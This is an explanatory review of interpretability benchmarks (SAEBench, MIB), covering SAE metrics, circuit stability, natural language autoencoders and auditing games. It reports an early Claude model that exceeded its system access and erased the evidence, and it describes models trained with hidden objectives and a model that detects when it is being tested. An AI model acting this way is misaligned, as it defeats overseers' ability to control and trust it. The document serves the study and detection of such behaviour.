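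Among the metrics Chanin audited, RAVEL provides the best support. Its combined score has very little noise and was one of the few that separated the similar Matryoshka SAEs. But the audit couldn't test it against known answers, and SAEs with mostly random directions have scored well on it. The lead in sparse probing is weaker support because scores on that metric were close together in SAEBench, and single runs with one latent can't resolve differences below about 0.035.

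Matryoshka SAEs also had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 on SynthSAEBench, where the scores don't depend on any SAEBench metric, so the design's advantage isn't limited to SAEBench. However, SynthSAEBench's artificial data is hierarchical, which suits this design.

The claim that Matryoshka SAEs get better at separating concepts as dictionaries grow is more doubtful, because it relied heavily on SCR. On absorption, they became slightly worse with width, while other designs became much worse. That still supports choosing Matryoshka SAEs for a large dictionary, but it means the nested loss only limits the harm from extra width.

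### What the audit leaves open

Chanin's tests of training and of similar SAEs all used one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The four very different SAEs were each trained only once, and the similar ones may not have converged in 300 million tokens. The tests with known answers rely mainly on one artificial dataset. Each of these limitations could change individual numbers, but different kinds of test would have to be wrong in the same direction for TPP to be a good metric.

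The audit found sae-probes reliable, which Chanin attributes to its 113 datasets and its method of choosing the penalty on probe weights. But this finding is also limited, because sae-probes, like ordinary sparse probing, ignores the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while SCR and TPP fell to about zero and RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. SCR and TPP detected this damage despite their faults, and a suite that replaced them with more probing would miss it.

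*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on probing alone. The latents most strongly associated with an answer may not be the ones that affect it. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Deleting the latent that ranked first for association barely changed that rate, but deleting the latent that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

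Guo and colleagues tested how well gradients and probes predict whether deleting a single latent makes an answer more or less likely, using four model–SAE pairs. In the cases where the deletion had an effect, gradients gave the right direction 91–97% of the time and probes 17–35%. The probes did worse than guessing at least partly because they read only the last token, so they predict no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens.

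Guo and colleagues chose latents within an SAE rather than ranking SAEs, so their results don't contradict Chanin's finding that probing scores track GT-MCC. An SAE with a high probing score may still contain latents that affect the model's answers, but the score doesn't show which ones, and the latents chosen by the probe may not be among them.

### Different features from different training runs

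Even if a metric had no noise, a researcher would still have to allow for luck in training the SAE. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), that SAEs with the same design and training data share only about 30% of their features when they are trained from different random seeds.

Each design can produce many different SAEs, so training one SAE of each design compares only a single sample from each. Running SAEBench again on the same two SAEs reduces the evaluation noise but not the uncertainty from having only one sample per design. Training each design at several levels of sparsity, as Karvonen and colleagues did, offers some protection against this uncertainty.

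Low overlap doesn't always make scores unstable, because different sets of latents can be equally useful. In Chanin's comparison of Matryoshka variants, the training seed explained 71% of the variation in ordinary sparse probing with one latent but only 8% in sae-probes. The number of datasets probably explains much of this difference. If a training run lacks a good latent for French, that lowers the average score much more in a test with five datasets than in one with 113. Claims about a single latent can still be unstable when an average over many concepts is stable.

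Researchers could also measure consistency between training runs, and Chanin cites a metric that Song and colleagues proposed for this. It would be useful but couldn't replace the other metrics. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the same directions every time, but they are hard to interpret, which is why researchers developed SAEs.

Latents can be unreliable within a single SAE too. Huang and colleagues found that when a sentence was reworded, latents in TopK SAEs that had been close to the activation cutoff became inactive in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. The audit's tests would not reveal this because none of them rewords the text.

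### How much circuits vary

A circuit's score depends on how researchers test it. Later papers cite *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) for showing that results can change with the way researchers ablate components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard looked for circuits in a small Llama model for a task in which the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. When they replaced ablated activations with counterfactual values, the circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 20% of inputs. When they used averages calculated separately for each token position, it did so on 41%.

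#### Resampling the examples

Méloux and colleagues mainly tested whether the same method would find the same circuit again. They bootstrapped 100 new datasets from each original one and ran the whole search on each. They used EAP-IG, one of the best methods on MIB, on GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. The tasks were IOI, the task about years, and choosing a singular or plural verb.

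To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The average was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, this means about 72% of each circuit's edges are also in the other. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average is at least 0.8.

Part of the instability comes from the model. When edges in GPT-2 Small were patched one at a time, without any approximation, an edge's effect varied between inputs by about half its average size. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. Keeping only the highest-scoring edges makes the instability worse, because a tiny change in score can move an edge in or out of the circuit.

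The choice of method made an even bigger difference. On the task about years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, but each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on only about 20% of inputs. If two nearly separate circuits match the full model's answers equally well, a good score can't show that either is the mechanism.

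The results for IOI are less convincing. Méloux and colleagues report an index of only 0.071 between two of the circuits, but these had just six and nine edges, and shared one. All the IOI circuits in that comparison had 12 edges or fewer and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Since none of them worked, it is unsurprising that they differed from each other. MIB's scores depend mostly on much larger circuits.

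#### A more stable method

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation by correcting an approximation in EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by an activation's total change. This treats the activation as changing by the same amount at every step between the two inputs. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that actually happened at that step:

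$$\text{score} = \sum_k \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_k (a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and from 3 to 4 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The true effect is 2 × 3 = 6, which is also what CEAP gives. EAP-IG averages the gradients to 1 and multiplies by the total change of 4, which gives 4.

The researchers drew four sets of 1,000 examples for each task and compared the circuits found from each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were about equally faithful. A leaderboard that scored only faithfulness would therefore not measure this overlap, which is CEAP's main advantage.

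*Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component only if it appears in the circuit often enough when parts of the data are randomly deleted. It reports high stability over 40 runs with different seeds on each of 100 image classes. Those experiments used image models, so they don't show that the approach would work as well on the language tasks in MIB.

#### Rewording the task

Better estimates don't help if the model uses different components for different wordings of the same task. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in GPT-2 Small's verb task. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence's template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, because people can express a task in countless ways.

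Méloux and colleagues found much less variation when they reworded prompts, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. The two results may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues did not reword the verb task and derived their circuits from scores averaged over a whole dataset, which would hide differences between sentences.

MIB offers some evidence against the stronger conclusion. The circuits that EAP-IG found in GPT-2 did about as well on the hidden IOI set, which uses different sentence templates, as on the public one, so circuits can work on wordings that researchers didn't use to find them. But many of MIB's circuits are large enough to contain several smaller ones, so this result doesn't show that the model handles every template the same way.

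#### Scores on single sentences

Miller and colleagues had noticed that a circuit that is faithful on average can score very poorly on one sentence. Wu and colleagues found a case in which the distance from perfect faithfulness was about 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 in a larger circuit.

Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so a sentence can get an extreme score when the full model's effect is close to zero. If switching between the two inputs changes the full model's output by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.2, the faithfulness is 20, although the two differ by just 0.19. One paper argues that these extreme scores are mostly harmless. In its experiments, the sentences with the worst scores usually had very small effects in the full model, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences. Averaging the effects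 over many sentences before dividing avoids most of the problem, whereas averaging the ratios lets a few sentences with tiny effects dominate the score.

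## What the suites leave out

More runs and larger samples would make these scores less noisy but wouldn't cover what the suites don't test. SAEBench depends mostly on already labelled concepts. MIB tests whether a method can locate a known computation, in models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Several of the year's most discussed methods can't be evaluated on either suite.

### Concepts without labels

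Six of SAEBench's eight metrics need labelled data or questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents. In the largest SAEs, which have about 65,000 latents, sparse probing with one latent per task uses at most 35 of them (0.05%). TPP deletes 20 latents for each of ten classes, so it uses at most 200 (0.3%).

The suites test a small sample of concepts, and the sample isn't random because it includes only concepts for which somebody had already built a dataset. An SAE might represent all of them well but have no latent for sarcasm, or for the suspicion that a question is a trap, and its score would be unaffected. SAEs would also be most useful for concepts without labeled datasets, because a researcher who has labels can train a linear probe instead.

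Automated interpretability partly answers this objection, because it needs no labels and samples the whole dictionary, but it can't detect a missing concept.

Labeled examples have also become easier to produce, since a language model can write them, as in AxBench. But AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, so its list was unlikely to include anything the SAEs had missed. A list drawn from a source unrelated to SAEs, such as the index of an encyclopedia, would be fairer.

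### Larger models and harder tasks

The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has taken activations from a model with a trillion parameters, about 125 times as many, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

The tasks are also much simpler than the behaviour that companies now investigate. Every question in MIB has a short answer, such as a name, a number or a letter. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain more access to a computer system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. A good score on IOI is little evidence that a method could explain such a series of actions.

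SAEBench's results suggest that rankings may not carry over to larger models. Reconstruction followed similar trends in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but the patterns on sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues say this raises questions about how the metrics themselves depend on model size.

If the cause is that the smaller model represents the concepts less well, as they believe, the rankings might become stable in models that represent them well. Dictionary width had similar effects in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which is mildly encouraging. But those two models are close in size, and a trillion-parameter model is more than a hundred times larger than either.

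*MIB* acknowledges that any set of models and tasks will be incomplete, and describes plans to keep updating the benchmark. One advantage of small models is that slow methods can be tested on them. Edge activation patching was already too slow for all but the two smallest language models in MIB. A benchmark built on a trillion-parameter model would exclude many more methods and most university researchers.

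### Where a mechanism is and what it does

The circuits that EAP-IG-inputs found for arithmetic in Llama-3.1 match the full model almost perfectly, but a list of connections doesn't show how Llama gets 91 from 27 + 64. The model might add the ones digits, carry the one and add the tens, or it might estimate that the answer is around 90 and separately work out that it ends in 1. A circuit could have the same score in either case.

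MIB's second leaderboard goes further by testing a hypothesis about one step of the computation. The hypothesis for arithmetic did badly, and *MIB* suggests that the carry may be absent or stored in a nonlinear form. So although Llama's arithmetic circuit is faithful, nobody using the benchmark could say what its parts compute.

Even a good score on the second leaderboard leaves much unexplained. In the questions about colours, DAS located the position of the correct option with more than 90% accuracy at the best layer of Gemma-2. But MIB's causal model treats the step that produces this position as a lookup table that assigns each question a number from 1 to 4. A researcher learns where Gemma-2 stores "fourth", but not how it computes that "brown" is the fourth option.

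A good score can also come from the kind of parallel pathway that Makelov and colleagues warned about, which Lamsiyah and colleagues explain in more detail. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on who gives the apple, but later layers ignore it. The second is normally 0, but later layers would respond to any other value. The activation is $h_b = (1, 0)$ on the original sentence and $h_c = (-1, 0)$ on the counterfactual. A method picks the direction halfway between the two axes, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and transfers the component along it:

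$$h' = h_b + \big((h_c - h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (1,0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (0,-1)$$

The second number is now −1, so the model changes its answer as predicted. The method gets credit for this pair of sentences, although the model doesn't use either number to choose its answer when nobody intervenes.

The best defence of MIB is that finding a mechanism is usually the first step towards explaining it, and is much easier to score because circuits can be compared automatically, without the judge that English explanations need. *MIB* mentions one benchmark, FIND, that scores how well AI agents describe the functions computed by parts of a model. But scoring a description reliably requires knowing the correct answer, and nobody yet knows the correct description of how Llama does arithmetic.

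### Unexpected findings

Researchers can't earn points on MIB for discovering something its designers did not expect. On the second leaderboard, the designers chose each causal model in advance. Suppose a new method revealed that Llama adds by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. This would be more important than locating the carry slightly more accurately, but the leaderboard has no variable for it, and the method's score on the carry might stay low.

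The IOI task in this track shows how much a benchmark depends on earlier discoveries. MIB's baselines search for variables inside four attention heads of GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues had identified while studying how the model performs the task. Entrants may look for corresponding heads in the other models, but the variables are fixed.

This track also excludes every example the model answers incorrectly, though its designers suggest that a later version could cover failures. The omission matters because people often use interpretability to find out why a model has done something wrong.

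Benchmark designers cannot include problems that nobody knows about yet. One such problem appeared in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Researchers at Anthropic examined it with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts that the text described an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

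A single success like this is hard to evaluate as evidence, because researchers are more likely to publish investigations that worked than ones that found nothing. To compare methods fairly, someone would have to hide something unexpected in a model and count how often each method finds it.

### Methods that don't fit the entry rules

An attribution graph shows which learned features contributed to a model's answer to one prompt. Šekrst and Geld describe a graph for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

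Such a graph can't enter MIB's circuit track as it stands. The track requires circuits made from the model's own components that work across a whole dataset. The graph covers only one prompt, and its features belong to a replacement model trained to imitate the original. A researcher could map the features onto attention heads and MLPs and average the results over many prompts, but the result would no longer show the step through Texas. Each graph also took a lot of human effort, so making one for every example in a dataset would be impractical.

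A suite could still test attribution graphs by scoring their predictions. Entrants would state which feature to replace and what the model should then answer. The organisers would make each replacement in the original model and count how often it gave the predicted answer. The Texas experiment already has this form.

Neither MIB nor SAEBench covers weight decomposition, which splits a model's weight matrices into simpler pieces instead of splitting its activations. Such a piece may be spread over several heads or MLPs, so MIB can't include it in a circuit as a component. MIB can't treat it as a set of coordinates for an activation either, because it is part of the weights. SAEBench can't test it because there are no latents to probe or delete.

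#### Natural language autoencoders

The tool that found the language problem in Claude Opus 4.6 also lacks latents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how it works. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. Researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

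$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that it is perfect. According to Šekrst and Geld, the autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English, then reconstruct the activation from that description. SAEBench could measure the reconstruction, but most of its other metrics require latents. MIB's second leaderboard requires a fixed set of coordinates that researchers can transfer between inputs, which an English description doesn't have. Researchers can edit the description instead. In one experiment, Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an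 activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between them. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. A suite that accepted this kind of edit could compare natural language autoencoders with SAEs and DAS on the same variables.

Such a test is needed because reconstruction is as questionable a guide here as it is for SAEs. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. For example, a verbalizer that repeated the preceding passage might allow a good reconstruction while giving the researcher no new information.

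Bazzani and Mossing found evidence that better reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more useful. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tracked several tests of usefulness, all of which improved early in training. Later, the autoencoders' texts became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

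### Reading individual neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that researchers had been wrong to think most neurons mix unrelated concepts. If he is right, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are less necessary, because people could study a network's own parts directly.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. He argues that other neurons start with one meaning and add related ones. One neuron in a language model responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

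In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, a 307,200-neuron model he had studied at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, but now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

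The sample is large enough, since chance would move a figure of 70% by only about 4 percentage points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" is a bigger problem. The earlier method scored a description by how well it predicted a neuron's activations, not by whether the neuron had one main meaning, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% doesn't show how much more predictable the neurons have become.

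Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote SAEBench, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. He also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, and possibly dangerous, when combined with a neuron for socks. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

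#### Could a suite test the claim?

SAEBench could test part of it by treating neurons as latents. Its sparse probing method comes from earlier work on neurons, and its interpretability test needs only a unit's activations. But that test uses random examples for comparison, so broad descriptions such as "pointed things" pass too easily.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend harder tests that include near misses and check whether a description fits one feature better than similar ones. For the InceptionV1 neuron, near misses would include blunt-faced dogs and rounded cars. For the language neuron, the description "words containing iy" would fail on "do it yourself", while a description broad enough to cover every offshoot might also predict activations that don't occur. The argument over definitions would then matter less, because a vague description would lose points whether or not its author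 considered it a single meaning.

The suite would also need a control, because people and language models are good at finding a common theme in almost any list. Organisers should apply the same procedure to random mixtures of neurons. If 60% of those also seemed to have one main job, 90% would be much less impressive. Neither SAEBench nor MIB includes this test, and neither checks Nanda's point about combinations. To check it, researchers would have to use their descriptions of two neurons to predict what happens when both are active.

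### Auditing games

In an auditing game, organisers train a model to have a hidden objective, and investigators try to uncover it. The game tests whether a tool helps with a job people might want to do before releasing a model.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) presented an early example. Its model had learned to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the objective. They used SAEs, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and analysis of the training data. This showed that an audit could work, but not how much the SAEs contributed. The researchers also compared eight techniques, but only after everyone knew the answer.

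Anthropic used an auditing game to measure how much natural language autoencoders help auditors. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Earlier tools had helped auditors mainly by leading them to the training data that caused the habits. In the new test, the auditors were AI agents with no access to that data. They identified the motivation 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

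This is better evidence of practical value than a high score on SAEBench, because it compares auditors with and without the tool. The tool made success at least four times as likely. But auditors with the tool still failed at least 85% of the time, so a failed audit would be very weak evidence that a model was safe.

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously. The organisers planted one motivation with many visible symptoms, whereas a real problem might have a single symptom that rarely appears. Anthropic also made the tool, the target and the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

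Games like this also don't measure false alarms, because the target model always has a hidden objective. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden objective, and auditors find it 15% of the time but also report one in 5% of the models that have none. Among 10,000 models, they would correctly flag 15 and wrongly flag 495. Including models without hidden objectives in the game would reveal these false alarms.

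An auditor can also win with a description that is useful but wrong about what the model is thinking. Anthropic's autoencoders indicated that Claude believed it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Other experiments, including some that edited the prompts to be more realistic, supported the finding. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that it might be a representation of artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested, since both would produce the same results.

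#### Smaller tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing broke auditing into smaller tasks that researchers can check. In one, Qwen3-8B had to predict a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the original text. The descriptions revealed information that the model had encoded but couldn't report.

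These tests depend on what a model can already do. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which left less hidden knowledge for a tool to reveal. A shared suite of such tests would need new questions as models improve.

Another task used 31 multiple-choice questions. A symbol marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the symbol and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then had to decide from the autoencoder's text whether the symbol was the cause. Neither the researchers' improvements to the autoencoder nor training beyond the early stages helped on this task.

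One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite another 2026 study, by Karvonen and others, in which several interpretability methods, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than reading the transcript did.

### Leaderboards and overfitting

Public leaderboards can encourage researchers to improve their scores without improving their methods. MIB's private test sets offer some protection, and there is little sign that entrants have overfitted to them.

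Just four teams entered the 2025 competition, and only one of them entered the variable track, so the leaderboards cover a small part of the field. This is a more immediate problem than overfitting to the private test set, which usually takes many attempts, or tuning towards the metrics. Tuning is the more plausible of the two, since one team chose its settings by their CPR and CMD on the validation data.

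SAEBench is more exposed to selective reporting because it has no hidden test set. Suppose someone trains ten equally good SAEs and reports only the best score. If their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the best of ten will average about $1.54s$ above the mean. In Chanin's audit, TPP with 50 deleted latents had a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. The best score would therefore be about 0.032 above the mean, which would look like an improvement of about a third.

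Ordinary tuning can inflate an SAE's benchmark scores, without any intention to mislead, when researchers choose the SAE using the same datasets and random seeds on which they report its scores. Nobody has measured how much this has affected published SAE results. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing an SAE with one set of datasets and seeds, then reporting its scores on another.

A hidden test set is also useful only if researchers submit methods to it. Anthropic and Goodfire tested their new methods on models and tasks they had chosen themselves. A company that can publish its own results has little reason to adapt an unusual method to a leaderboard's file format.
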